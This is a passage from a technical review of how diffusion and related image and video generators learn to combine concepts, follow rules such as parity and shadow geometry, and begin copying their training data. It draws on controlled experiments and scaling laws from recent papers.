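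Yang and colleagues then trained a diffusion model on the coloured circles and found the same pattern in its error on small blue ones. The double descent that Marion and Wu found in FID is different, because it concerned images like those in the training set. Whether progress reverses depends on the random starting values, and in simulations with many dimensions it slowed without reversing. In the theory, learning can also fail permanently if mixing entries suppress w₂₂ before it can grow.

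### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit

Park and colleagues argue that at the sharp turn, the model can already control size and colour separately, but its response to the prompt doesn't yet make use of this. They tested successive checkpoints with two interventions that leave the weights unchanged:

- Overprompting exaggerates the requested colour. If the usual values for blue are (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the prompt goes as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
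- A latent intervention edits the vector h into which the network converts the prompt. It adds a multiple of the "blue" component and subtracts a multiple of the "large" one.

In all five runs, both interventions produced small blue circles from about update 6,000. Ordinary prompts did so at around update 8,000 in some runs and not at all in others. On CelebA, with images of women wearing hats withheld from training, latent interventions began to work at around 500,000 updates, while ordinary prompts failed throughout 2 million.

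An intervention may supply an ability instead of revealing one. Overprompting exaggerates the concept the model gets wrong, and the latent intervention directly makes the object bluer and smaller. The reported numbers also favour the interventions. For overprompting, Park and colleagues report the best of five colour settings, one of which is the ordinary prompt, so it could hardly do worse than that prompt. For the latent intervention, they searched over 16 combinations of strengths.

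Timing is the main evidence against this objection. The same searches failed at earlier checkpoints, so a strong intervention alone does not explain their later success. In every run, the two methods began to work at about the same update, which coincided with the turn in concept space. Classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that amplifies the difference a prompt makes to the denoiser's output, also became effective only after the turn.

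Park and colleagues took the part of the network that converts the prompt into h from the final checkpoint and inserted it into earlier ones. In some runs but not others, this produced the right images about as early as the other interventions did. Even the successes are ambiguous, because the inserted weights had been trained for longer than the rest of the network.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, used much less constrained interventions, which had more scope to supply an ability the model lacked. Their images show two overlapping shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". To steer the trained model, they froze it, fitted a vector to images of the combination they wanted, and added the vector to either the text embedding or the U-Net's middle layer. If steering could supply any ability, it should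 work regardless of what the model had learned.

When the training captions omitted a concept, steering did better than prompting but still often failed, even though the training images showed the concept and the vector was fitted to pictures of it. Average accuracy was below 0.30 when captions specified fewer than two of the four concepts (the colour and shape of each object). When no training image had a square in front, prompts for one failed, but steering the text embedding succeeded more than half the time. The model may already have been able to move squares to the front, or the fitted vector may have contributed part of that ability.

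So the interventions do seem to depend on something already in the weights, but it is less certain that the model has the whole ability before prompts can elicit it. Either way, a failed prompt is poor evidence that an ability is absent. Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers could keep a model from learning a harmful concept by filtering the data until the concept falls below its threshold, without removing every example, but they tested for the ability only with ordinary requests. In Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell sharply when a concept appeared in less than about 1 percent of the images, but less for steering than for prompting.

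### The effect of ambiguous captions

Captions often leave out what a picture makes obvious. For example, people rarely write "red strawberry". Park and colleagues show an image generator returning a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry". To reproduce this, they trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, with the word "red" removed from some of the red triangle captions, and then tested the models on a blue triangle.

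The more captions Park and colleagues masked, the longer the model took to learn the combination. With heavier masking, the triangles came out purple, and eventually red. When a caption contains only "triangle" and the pictured triangle is always red, the model can lower its loss by treating red as part of the word's meaning. Park and colleagues summarize the effect with a colour target of 1 − m, where m is the share of captions masked and 1 stands for blue. Masking half the captions gives a target of 0.5, which is purple. This formula describes the results but doesn't follow from the loss.

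Masking also widened the gap between ordinary prompts and interventions. With half the captions masked, overprompting reached 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000 updates, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, compared several kinds of conditioning on the eight classes of shapes. They trained diffusion transformers on four classes and measured accuracy on all eight:

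| Information given during training | Training classes | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values of all concepts | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Text descriptions | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Text descriptions with some concepts omitted | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |

Switching from exact values to text lowered accuracy even on the training classes, so part of the decline isn't specific to new combinations. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because accuracy on the training classes stayed about the same. Omitting concepts from the captions nearly eliminated success at distance 2, which is a strong reason to complete captions before training.

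Many developers omit some captions during training because classifier-free guidance needs a model that can also run without them. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports that this severely harmed a model's ability to combine shapes and colours it had not seen together. The harm may depend on the setup, since Park and colleagues dropped the conditioning in 20 percent of cases and still observed the sharp turn towards the withheld combination.

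### Continuous and discrete training objectives

Diffusion models predict continuous values, such as the clean image or the noise. Other image generators divide an image into patches and represent each by an entry in a fixed codebook. MaskGIT, one such generator, hides some of these entries and learns to predict their index numbers from the rest. Farid and colleagues found that MaskGIT was much worse at combining concepts than a diffusion transformer. With exact concept values, its accuracy was 85.6 percent on the training classes, 52.4 percent at distance 1 and 0.7 percent at distance 2.

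The two models differ in several ways, so the researchers changed one feature at a time. Diffusion transformers learned the combinations with images compressed by either a continuous or a codebook-based encoder. A model that predicts hidden patches, as MaskGIT does, but uses diffusion to generate continuous values also succeeded. The largest improvement came from having MaskGIT predict a mixture of bell curves over continuous values instead of index numbers. This change involves no denoising, so continuous prediction seems to matter more than diffusion itself.

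Transformers that generate an image one patch at a time showed the same difference. At distance 2, the version with continuous values scored 46.9 percent and the version with index numbers scored 6.2 percent, although their accuracies on the training classes were close (90.2 and 86.7 percent). Varying MaskGIT's learning rate, depth, batch size and training length didn't close the gap. Adding a second loss, which trains the network to predict its own continuous internal activations for hidden patches, narrowed it.

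The cause is still unknown. Farid and colleagues speculate that continuous losses help a network keep concepts separate internally. One relevant difference is that the distance between index numbers is meaningless. A slightly wrong shade of blue gives a small squared error, while a neighbouring codebook entry counts as just as wrong as any other incorrect entry. The continuous model also did better in their experiment on driving videos. On withheld pairings of time of day and turning direction, it outperformed the discrete model by 161 and 207 percent, though both had low absolute accuracy.

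### Several objects and larger models

Continuous objectives do not solve the problem for more complicated scenes. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) rendered scenes with up to ten objects and trained diffusion models of about 90 million weights on three tasks. The tasks were to give a sphere and a cube the right colours, draw the right number of spheres in a given colour, and place a sphere of a given colour at the right angle to another. Each task has 10 × 10 combinations, and the researchers withheld 0 to 80 percent of them from training.

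As more combinations were withheld from training, the models became less accurate on them, even though the training data still included every colour, count and angle. Colours were the easiest to recombine, then counts, then angles. With half the combinations withheld, the models confused similar colours or drew one sphere too many or too few, but their errors in angle showed no clear pattern. More training images improved accuracy on all three tasks but did not eliminate the decline.

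Counting was also unstable during training, even with no combinations withheld. On 10,000 images, accuracy peaked early and then declined while the training loss kept falling, and the highest counts failed first. Yang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case, because the model got worse at requests that were in its training data. Placing the spheres in a regular layout raised accuracy substantially, so the variety of possible positions explains part of the difficulty.

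Models may also learn multi-object scenes in steps. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tracked colours, shapes, the pairing of colours with shapes, and spatial relations throughout training, and found that diffusion transformers learn a two-object task in distinct stages. The models learned the task well even when the text embeddings had no semantic structure, so relations this simple don't require a pretrained text encoder.

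Tests on large text-to-image models are fewer and less controlled. Park and colleagues show examples in which overprompting helps Stable Diffusion v1.4 combine concepts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion to draw a more accurate beaker, a person walking left and a rainbow in shades of grey, after prompts alone had failed. These examples show that testing a finished model with prompts can underestimate its abilities, but they don't show when it acquired them.

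Jeong and colleagues also followed a large model, but only during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 captioned images, training small add-on matrices instead of the full model, and tested it on the same prompts. The loss fell for both spatial relations and counting, but accuracy rose for spatial relations and declined for counting. The decline in counting matches the instability in their smaller models, although a model already trained on a vast dataset may behave differently from one learning to count for the first time.

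## Rules that link many parts of an image

To draw the right number of objects or a shadow of the right length, a model must follow a rule that spans the whole image. With photographs, it is hard to tell when a model has learned such a rule, because nobody can list every image that obeys it. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) avoided this problem in *The two clocks and the innovation window* by using images so small that a computer can check each one exactly.

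### A task with an exact answer

Each image has 36 pixels, and each pixel is either +1 or −1. The pixels form groups of size G, and every group must contain an even number of −1s, a property called even parity. For G = 3, a group can be + + +, − − +, − + − or + − −. A larger G makes the rule harder to learn because each pixel depends on more of the others.

The other pixels in a group determine the last one, so there are 2^(36 − 36/G) valid images. For G = 3, that is about 17 million out of 69 billion images, so about 1 in 4,096 images of random pixels obeys the rule. A model that had learned the rule perfectly from 4,096 training images would reproduce one of them by chance at about the same rate. Rates well above these are a clear sign of rule-following or copying.

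Wang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers for a million updates of 256 images each and generated samples along the way. They define the rule-learning time as the first update at which more than 90 percent of samples reliably obey the rule. Copying starts when more than about 10 percent of samples match a training image. They call the interval between the two the innovation window, because most samples in it obey the rule and are new.

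### A race between the rule and copying

These are the rule-learning times for a network with 16.5 million weights and 4,096 training images:

| Group size G | Allowed patterns per group | Updates needed to learn the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | About 1,000 |
| 3 | 4 | About 10,000 |
| 4 | 8 | About 100,000 |
| 6 | 32 | About 100,000, but not in every run |
| 9 or more | 256 or more | Not learned within 1,000,000 |

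The start of copying hardly depended on G, even when the network never learned the rule. It depended on the number of training images N:

start of copying ≈ 35 · N^1.14 updates

For N = 4,096, N^1.14 is about 13,100, so copying starts at around update 460,000. With G = 3, the network has about 450,000 updates in which it generates valid new images. If the rule is hard enough, copying starts before the network learns it. Accuracy can still rise after that, because the copied training images obey the rule, but the network no longer produces new images.

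More data delays copying but has little effect on when the network learns the rule. The formula puts the start of copying at about 95,000 updates for N = 1,024 and 210,000 for N = 2,048, and the network didn't learn the rule for G = 6 at either size. It learned the rule at N = 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Larger networks learn the rule sooner but also copy sooner, so the time between the two isn't necessarily longer.

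Copying can't be the only reason networks miss hard rules. With 65,536 images, by the formula, copying would begin at about 11 million updates, far beyond the end of training, yet only one of three runs learned the rule for G = 6 before training ended. The smallest network, with 2.2 million weights, hardly copied at all and still failed to learn the rule for G of 9 or more in the time available.

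It is also unclear whether any of the networks learned parity as a general rule. For G = 6, each group has only 32 allowed patterns, and each pattern appears about 128 times in each position among 4,096 training images. A network could succeed by memorizing the 32 patterns. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that the networks generated valid groups absent from the training data, so the new images were mostly new combinations of familiar groups.

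### One training run in detail

Wang and colleagues examined a run with G = 3 and N = 4,096 to see what changes at these two times. They generated images from the same 2,048 starting noises at successive checkpoints. Within a few hundred updates, the pixels settled near +1 or −1. Between updates 10,000 and 30,000, nearly all the starting noises switched together from producing rule-breaking images to producing valid ones.

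Copying began much more gradually and at different times for different starting noises. Images switched back and forth between new and copied, slightly more often towards copied. Even before copying passed the threshold, the new images differed from their nearest training image in fewer and fewer pixels. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found a similar early drift towards the training images with faces.

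The denoising loss shows the same two changes. Wang and colleagues measured it on training images, on valid images withheld from training, and on images of random pixels. At first the three losses were equal. When the network learned the rule, the loss on random images separated from the other two, and when copying began, the loss on withheld images rose above the loss on training images. Both changes appeared in the loss before they appeared in the samples. The losses separated only at intermediate noise levels, between about 0.1 and 2.

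The best possible denoiser for the full set of valid images explains why this range matters. Let tⱼ = tanh(xⱼ/σ²), which is the best estimate of pixel j from its own noisy value, as in the two-point dataset in the first section. Using the whole group, the best estimate of pixel 1 is

D₁ = (t₁ + t₂t₃…t_G) / (1 + t₁t₂…t_G)

The other pixels contribute only through the product t₂t₃…t_G. Suppose pixel 1 has a noisy value of 0, which gives no hint of its true value, and the others are at +1 or −1. At σ = 1, the product has a size of 0.58 for G = 3, 0.11 for G = 9 and less than 0.0001 for G = 36. It shrinks further under heavier noise. It is close to 1 under light noise, but then almost every pixel is already clear from its own value. The rule therefore helps only at intermediate noise levels, and helps less as the groups get larger.

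Wang and colleagues also mapped which noisy inputs the denoiser pulls towards which images. They took a training image and flipped two pixels in one group, which gives another valid image. Flipping either pixel alone gives an image that breaks the rule. These four images form the corners of a square, and the researchers ran the denoiser on inputs across the plane of that square.

At update 14,000, each of the four corners attracted a region of about the same size. By update 119,000, the regions of the two valid images had expanded equally into those of the rule-breaking images. By update 492,000, the training image's region had spread into that of the new valid image, so the denoiser returned the training image even for some inputs closer to the new one.

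This last change also explains why a few rule-breaking images reappear late in training. On its way to a training image, a sample can pass close to a rule-breaking one. At low noise, the denoiser still pulls its input towards the nearest image with pixels of +1 and −1, whether or not that image follows the rule, so the sample can get stuck at the rule-breaking image.

### Why a count is easier than a product

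The number of pixels a rule connects does not reliably predict how hard the rule is to learn. Wang and colleagues trained the same network on images in which exactly K of the 36 pixels are +1. This rule spans the whole image, yet the network learned it in roughly 1,000 updates, about as fast as parity with G = 2. Learning speed varied little for values of K from 3 to 18.

They explain this by writing each rule as a penalty that is zero for valid images:

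count: (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₆ − (2K − 36))²

parity of one group: (x₁x₂…x_G − 1)²

To correct a pixel under the count rule, the network needs only the sum of the pixels. Under the parity rule, it needs the product of all the other pixels in the group. The sum is still nearly right if one pixel is left out, but the product becomes no better than a random guess, so learning only part of it doesn't help the network.

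Pairwise correlations differ in the same way. A fixed count keeps the sum of the pixels constant, which can be detected from the covariance. Parity with G = 2 can also be detected from the covariance, because the two pixels in each group are always equal. For parity with G = 3 or more, the mean and covariance are the same as for random pixels. Bardone and colleagues found that networks learn pairwise correlations in photographs before higher-order structure, so it makes sense that networks learn fixed counts and G = 2 parity early.

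Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, analyse training when pairwise correlations don't help. They prove that in a two-layer network with small initial weights, each output pixel at first comes to depend almost entirely on its own noisy value. Training would never restore its dependence on the other pixels if that dependence were exactly zero, and can take a long time to increase it from near zero.

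Their experiments found similar behaviour in a U-Net with attention trained on pictures of 16 parentheses, in which each kind appeared an even number of times. The network soon drew clear symbols, but throughout training it obeyed this rule only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. With 8 parentheses, it eventually copied many training images but still broke the rule in 25 percent of samples.

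Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures of four handwritten digits in which the top two add up to the same number as the bottom two. A diffusion transformer reached about 90 percent accuracy, mostly by copying, and a U-Net reached 20.6 percent. Less than 0.5 percent of the samples from either network were valid combinations absent from the training data. The theorem does not strictly cover this task, because large digits at the top tend to go with large digits at the bottom. The networks still drew each digit largely separately at first, perhaps because this correlation is weak at the level of pixels.

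Some puzzles combine many simple rules. In a 6-by-6 Latin square, each of six symbols appears once in every row and every column, and Sudoku adds the same requirement for 2-by-3 blocks. When only the row rule applied, Wang and colleagues' network learned it in about 1,000 updates. With the full puzzles, the columns became correct much later than the rows, although the same rule applies to both. Many of the generated puzzles were valid and new, but accuracy stayed lower than on the easy parity tasks.

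The puzzles also show that when copying starts depends on how the data are encoded. When six numbers represented each cell instead of one, copying stayed below the threshold in most tasks for a million updates. Wang and colleagues suggest that this encoding puts valid puzzles further apart, so a training example's region has to expand further before it includes neighbouring puzzles. The constant of 35 in the copying formula therefore applies only to their parity setup.

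### Models that generate one pixel at a time

Autoregressive models, which generate pixels in a fixed order, go through the same two changes much sooner. For a transformer of similar size trained on N images, Wang and colleagues fitted a copying time of about 2.1 · N^0.97 updates. With 4,096 images, that is about 6,700 updates, roughly 70 times fewer than the diffusion model needed. The transformer learned parity with G = 6 after 2,000 to 20,000 updates, depending on the run. Within a few thousand updates of the first copies, nearly all samples were copies.

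Wang and colleagues suspect that diffusion models are slower than autoregressive models both to learn parity and to copy training images because they get fresh noise at every update, while an autoregressive model trains on the same sequences repeatedly. Predicting pixels in a fixed order also makes parity easier to find, because the last pixel in each group follows from the ones before it. The loss on that last pixel fell first. When the model began copying, the loss fell on every pixel from about the eleventh onwards. For G = 6, the first 11 pixels can take 1,024 valid forms, so only about four of the 4,096 training images start with the same 11 pixels.

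A fixed order helps less when no cell can be worked out from the ones before it. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that autoregressive models with 22 to 134 million weights solved none of its 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles, while masked diffusion models improved with size. *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models* (2024), which used abstract rules from visual reasoning puzzles, found no exact copy of a training sample, or even of a single row, among 800,000 samples from a diffusion transformer, while the autoregressive models copied whole rows and samples.

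### Shadows that are almost right

Unlike parity, which is either right or wrong, a shadow's length can be almost right. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net on 4,000 drawings of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The sun and the shadow had to be on opposite sides of the pole, and a straight line had to pass through the sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow.

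About 30 percent of the generated images lacked a recognizable sun, pole or shadow. In the rest, only one image had the sun and shadow on the same side, but few had exactly the right shadow length. The researchers used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how closely the lengths followed the straight-line rule. R² rose from 0.19 at epoch 200 to 0.85 at epoch 400, then stayed there until epoch 4,000. Ten times as much data, larger networks and 64-by-64-pixel images did not help much either.

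In these drawings, the sun was always twice as high as the pole, which made the correct shadow exactly as long as the sun's horizontal distance from the pole. The network only had to make these two lengths equal, so complicated multiplication can't explain why it failed to match them exactly. A more likely reason is that a shadow one pixel too long changes very little of the image and adds very little to the loss.

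Han and colleagues attribute the plateau to the training objective, based on a proof that a small network always has some error on such a rule. But the proof assumes a network that processes each patch separately, so the output for one patch can't depend on the noisy content of another. Such a network could not link the shadow to the sun under any objective. The U-Net in the experiment has attention layers and no such restriction, so the proof does not explain its plateau.

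Guiding generation with a classifier raised R² from 0.85 to 0.90. The improvement was small partly because the classifiers could tell exact relations from approximate ones only 60 to 80 percent of the time.

### Counting, geometry and physics in finished models

Large image models train on so many pictures that they probably have time to learn a rule before any widespread copying starts. When they break a rule, it is more likely because training provides too weak a signal for it or because the request differs too much from the training data.

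Parity is a poor explanation for counting errors, because a fixed count of pixels is one of the easiest rules to learn. To count objects, a model must first work out which pixels belong to each one, and objects can be anywhere. Jeong and colleagues found that a regular layout improved counting, which suggests that this step is a large part of the problem.

The parity results are more relevant to garbled text, where each letter looks right but the word is nonsense. Lu and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 English words and another on 1,000 Chinese characters. Both models first produced blurred shapes, then clear but nonsensical combinations, and finally copies of training examples. When two large models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, generated images containing text, they also relied mainly on the area around each symbol. That reliance is consistent with the same cause but doesn't establish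 it, because the researchers did not follow either model through training.

Han and colleagues show geometric errors in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, such as shadows pointing in the wrong direction and incorrect mirror reflections. They selected these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. The errors are also larger than those in the sun-and-pole experiment, where the model almost always got the direction right. Unlike the images in that experiment, photographs contain clouds, several light sources and objects outside the frame, which make the relation between light and shadow much harder to infer.

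Video models can break even simple physical rules when a scene falls outside the range of their training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on simulated balls moving at constant speed. Given the first three frames, the best model had an average velocity error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger networks reliably reduced it. The models tended to imitate the nearest training example. For instance, a model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball turn around.

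New combinations of familiar objects were easier. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of object combinations in the training data from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67 to 10 percent. The number of videos also rose tenfold, so the improvement may not come from variety alone.

Realistic motion is weak evidence that a model has learned a physical law. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) tested models on real scenes and found that visual realism did not imply physical understanding, although some models handled particular cases well, such as paint smearing on glass. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three open models for motion with different values of gravity, bounciness and other properties, then calculated the values in the generated videos from the objects' paths.

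Two of the three models often produced smooth motion with the wrong value for a physical constant such as gravity, and that value depended more on the starting noise than on the request. In one model's videos of a thrown ball, gravity stayed nearly the same for a given starting noise, whatever value the researchers requested. The test scenes were simple drawings, unlike most of the models' training data, which may have made the requests harder to follow. Averaging over many starting noises would hide this pattern, because the average can look reasonable even if no single video has that value.

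## When models begin to copy their training data

In the parity experiments, a larger training set delayed copying but hardly changed how long the network took to learn the rule. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of faces. They also found that the number of updates before copying begins is proportional to N, the number of training examples.

### Good samples first, copies later

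Bonnaire and colleagues reduced CelebA photographs to 32-by-32-pixel grayscale images and trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 of them. Their main network had 4 million weights, which they did not average during training. Each update used 512 images, or the whole training set if it was smaller. At 40 checkpoints per run, they generated 10,000 images, computed the FID against photographs outside the training set, and counted copies with the ratio test.

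The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 updates, whatever N was, and then stayed flat. Copying began at

start of copying ≈ 300 · N updates

For N = 1,024, copying should begin after about 307,000 updates, so the network generates good new faces for roughly 200,000 updates before then. Checkpoints on either side fit this estimate. None of the generated images were copies at update 190,000, and 47.2 percent were at update 1,620,000.

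| Training images N | Good samples from update | Copying from update |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1,230,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9,830,000 |

With 128 images, the model starts copying before its samples are good, so no stopping point gives good samples without copying. By these round numbers, copying would start just as the samples become good at N ≈ 333.

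The denoising loss gives an earlier warning of copying. At a low noise level (σ of about 0.14), the losses on training images and unseen images were indistinguishable at first. They began to differ at a time that was also proportional to N, but consistently before the first copies appeared. A network apparently has to overfit for a while before its samples are affected.

Wider networks produce good samples sooner, but they also start copying sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues varied the basic number of channels in the U-Net from 16 to 64, which gave networks of 1 to 16 million weights, and found that the number of updates needed to reach each stage was inversely proportional to the width. With 64 channels instead of 32, good samples should therefore appear at about update 50,000, and copying at N = 1,024 should begin at about update 150,000. Because both numbers shrink by the same factor, a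 wider network doesn't need a larger dataset to have a safe stopping point, at least over this range of sizes.

### Repetition does not explain the delay

Repetition might explain the law, if a network starts to copy an image once it has trained on it often enough. With 512 images per update, a network that trains for 300 · N updates uses each image about 154,000 times, whatever the number of training images N.

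Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether repetition alone causes copying by using the entire training set at every update, for N between 128 and 512 images. After τ updates, each network had used each of its images exactly τ times. The number of updates before copying began was still proportional to N, so a network with four times as many images needed about four times as many repetitions of each image before it started copying. If repetition alone were the cause, all the networks would have started copying at the same update.

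Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, agree that the number of updates is what matters. In their numerical checks, copying began after essentially the same number of updates when they switched from small batches to the full dataset. Marion and Wu's sweeps suggest instead that the number of passes through the data matters, because doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of updates before the losses diverged.

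The range of batch sizes may explain the disagreement. Marion and Wu used small batches, which give noisy gradients, so a larger batch can make each update more useful. Once the gradient is accurate, enlarging the batch further should make little difference, and the number of updates would become the relevant measure. These experiments don't confirm this, but training the same U-Net with batch sizes from 16 images to the full dataset would test it.

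### Why the time grows with N

To explain the law, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a network simple enough to solve, called a random-feature model. It has h hidden units whose incoming weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the matrix A that combines the units' outputs φ(x) into a score:

S(x) = A φ(x) / √h

The data come from a bell curve in d dimensions, and the noise level is fixed. Since the score is linear in A, training splits into independent directions, as it does for the linear denoiser. In suitable units of training time, the error along each direction shrinks as

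exp(−c · (d/h) · λ · τ)

where c depends only on the noise level and λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix U, the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over training examples and noise draws. The time needed to learn a direction is therefore proportional to 1/λ.

When h is much larger than N, and N is much larger than d, the eigenvalues form separate groups:

| Number of eigenvalues | Approximate size | Learning time | Effect of learning these directions |
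|---|---|---|---|
| d | h/d | Independent of N | The network learns the smooth score of the whole population |
| N | h/N | Proportional to N | The network fits sharp features around individual examples |
| h − N − d | Constant | – | No change in either the training or the test loss |

The factor (d/h) · λ in the exponent determines how fast the model learns each direction. It is about 1 for an eigenvalue of size h/d and about d/N for one of size h/N, so doubling the training set halves the second rate and leaves the first unchanged. With d = 100, N = 3,200 and h = 6,400, for example, 100 directions describe the population and 3,200 describe the sample.

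In this theory, training and test loss first fall together, and then learning along the slow directions lowers the training loss but raises the test loss. The theory explains why overfitting starts at a time proportional to N, but it doesn't cover the images the model generates. The evidence that copies appear soon after overfitting starts comes from the experiments with faces.

Favero and colleagues give a more intuitive reason for the factor of N. To copy, a denoiser must learn a separate small field of arrows around each training example, pointing at that example. They call such a field a scorelet. At low noise, only 1/N of the training inputs fall near any one example, so each scorelet has 1/N of the weight in the loss. Every input, by contrast, helps the denoiser learn the score of the whole population.

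They work this out for kernel methods, which describe very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, and obtain a lower bound on the time needed to fit the scorelets:

time to fit scorelets ≳ N / σ^ν

The exponent ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. It is 1 for a common kind of wide network, where halving the noise level doubles the bound, and 2 for random features, where halving it quadruples the bound. In simulations with one hidden layer, the fitting time scaled with both N and σ as predicted, even when the weights could move much further than the theory assumes.

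### The law in larger models and in text

Favero and colleagues also tested the law on networks much larger than those of Bonnaire and colleagues. They trained U-Nets with about half a billion weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 updates. By the end, the share of samples that were copies ranged from 1 percent for the largest training set to 100 percent for the smaller ones. Training and validation loss again separated at a time roughly proportional to N. A fit to training sets of up to 2,048 images predicted this time for 16,384 images to within 12 percent.

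The two groups' results differ on image quality. In the face experiments, the FID was flat from update 100,000 onwards, so stopping at any point between then and the start of copying gave about the same quality. On CIFAR-10, the FID improved until about the time the losses separated and then got worse. At that turning point, Favero and colleagues' network trained on 16,384 images had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. Stopping such a network much too early therefore also reduces image quality.

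They found the same scaling when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on sets of up to 8,192 captioned images. Between updates 8,192 and 262,144, the similarity of generated images to their nearest training images doubled.

Copying also began at a time proportional to the number of training examples when Favero and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model on text. The model had 165 million weights, and the training sets contained 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters from Wikipedia. Many copies had only a few wrong letters, such as "tierra dul fuego" for "tierra del fuego". Autoregressive models copied much sooner than diffusion models in the parity task, but a single artificial task is weak evidence about language, and Favero and colleagues did not train an autoregressive model on the Wikipedia passages.

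### What early stopping gives up

A model stopped before it starts copying may still not have learned what it needed to. Favero and colleagues show this with the artificial grammar described earlier. In one version, a network needs about 4,096 examples to learn all three levels of rules. A network trained on 16,384 sequences began to produce valid new ones after about 4,096 updates, well before it started copying. A network trained on only 256 sequences produced valid ones only by copying its training data.

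Learning a five-level grammar requires about 10,000 examples, and the network had 1,024. It learned the lower levels before it began copying, but its sequences obeyed the top two levels only once it had started to reproduce training data. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see it improve and would keep training. If training stops early, the model generates sequences whose parts are correct but don't fit together, and the only real remedy is more data.

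### Overfitting without copying

The experiments so far might suggest that a gap between training and test loss always leads to copying soon afterwards. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, prove that it doesn't have to. They analyse kernel methods in which N grows in proportion to the data dimension d, with a separate denoiser for each noise level:

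| Training time | Loss | Generated samples |
|---|---|---|
| About d | Test loss reaches its minimum | New, with an approximation of the data's covariance |
| A higher power of d | Training loss approaches zero while test loss is high | New, but the denoiser has forgotten the covariance |
| Longer than any power of d | Training loss reaches its minimum | Copies of the training examples |

In the middle phase, the denoiser fits its training inputs with narrow bumps around the training examples. A generated sample's path almost never enters these bumps, because in a high-dimensional space it stays nearly perpendicular to every training example. The model has overfitted badly and its samples are poor, but they aren't copies. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove their result about generated samples only up to the onset of overfitting.

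The earlier accounts by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues both place the start of memorization at a time proportional to N. In the new theory, however, N is proportional to d, so a time proportional to N marks the start of overfitting, and copying begins far later.

For image models, the experiments are a better guide than this theory. The networks it describes can generate only samples from a bell curve, whatever the data look like, and they lack the local filters of a U-Net. Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, which probably brings generated samples close enough to training images for the bumps to matter. The theory does show that a loss gap warns of copying but doesn't measure it.

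### Capacity, step size and architecture

Favero and colleagues write that the prevailing explanation of novelty before their work was limited capacity, meaning that a model generalizes because it is too small to store its training set. Consistent with this view, Kadkhodaie and colleagues found in an influential 2023 study that networks trained on separate sets of images learned the same denoiser if they were small relative to their training sets, while larger networks copied their training images.

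Favero and colleagues repeated the comparison during training, using two networks that were large enough to copy their training data and were each trained on a separate set of 2,048 faces. Until copying began, the networks produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise. After that, each network's images moved towards its own training set. Large models therefore also pass through a stage in which networks trained on different data agree. The earlier drift that Garnier-Brun and colleagues found suggests that this stage may end less abruptly than the loss curves imply.

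*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies capacity by comparing two idealized denoisers. One captures the population, and the other uses its parameters to store training examples. The hypothesis is that their training losses are enough to predict whether a real network with the same number of parameters will copy. This could explain why small networks don't copy large datasets. But the comparison doesn't include training time, so it can't explain why the same network generates only new faces at update 190,000 and copies nearly half the time at update 1,620,000.

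Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measured how the effect of capacity grows with network size. They trained U-Nets with 6.7 to 83 million weights on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images. For each combination of network size and dataset size, they trained four networks on different images. They then estimated how much information a generated image contains about which network produced it. One image is enough to identify its source if the networks copy, but it contains no information about the source if they have all learned the same distribution.

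This quantity fell gradually as the training-set size N increased, and the transition spanned more than a tenfold range of N. The critical size, at the centre of the transition, grew roughly in proportion to the width of the network. The fitted law also predicted results for network and dataset sizes outside the range used to fit it.

Training speed might account for part of this result. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, copying begins at about 300 · N · (32/W) updates for a network of width W. After τ updates, the largest training set that a network has begun to copy is therefore

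N ≈ τ · W / 9,600

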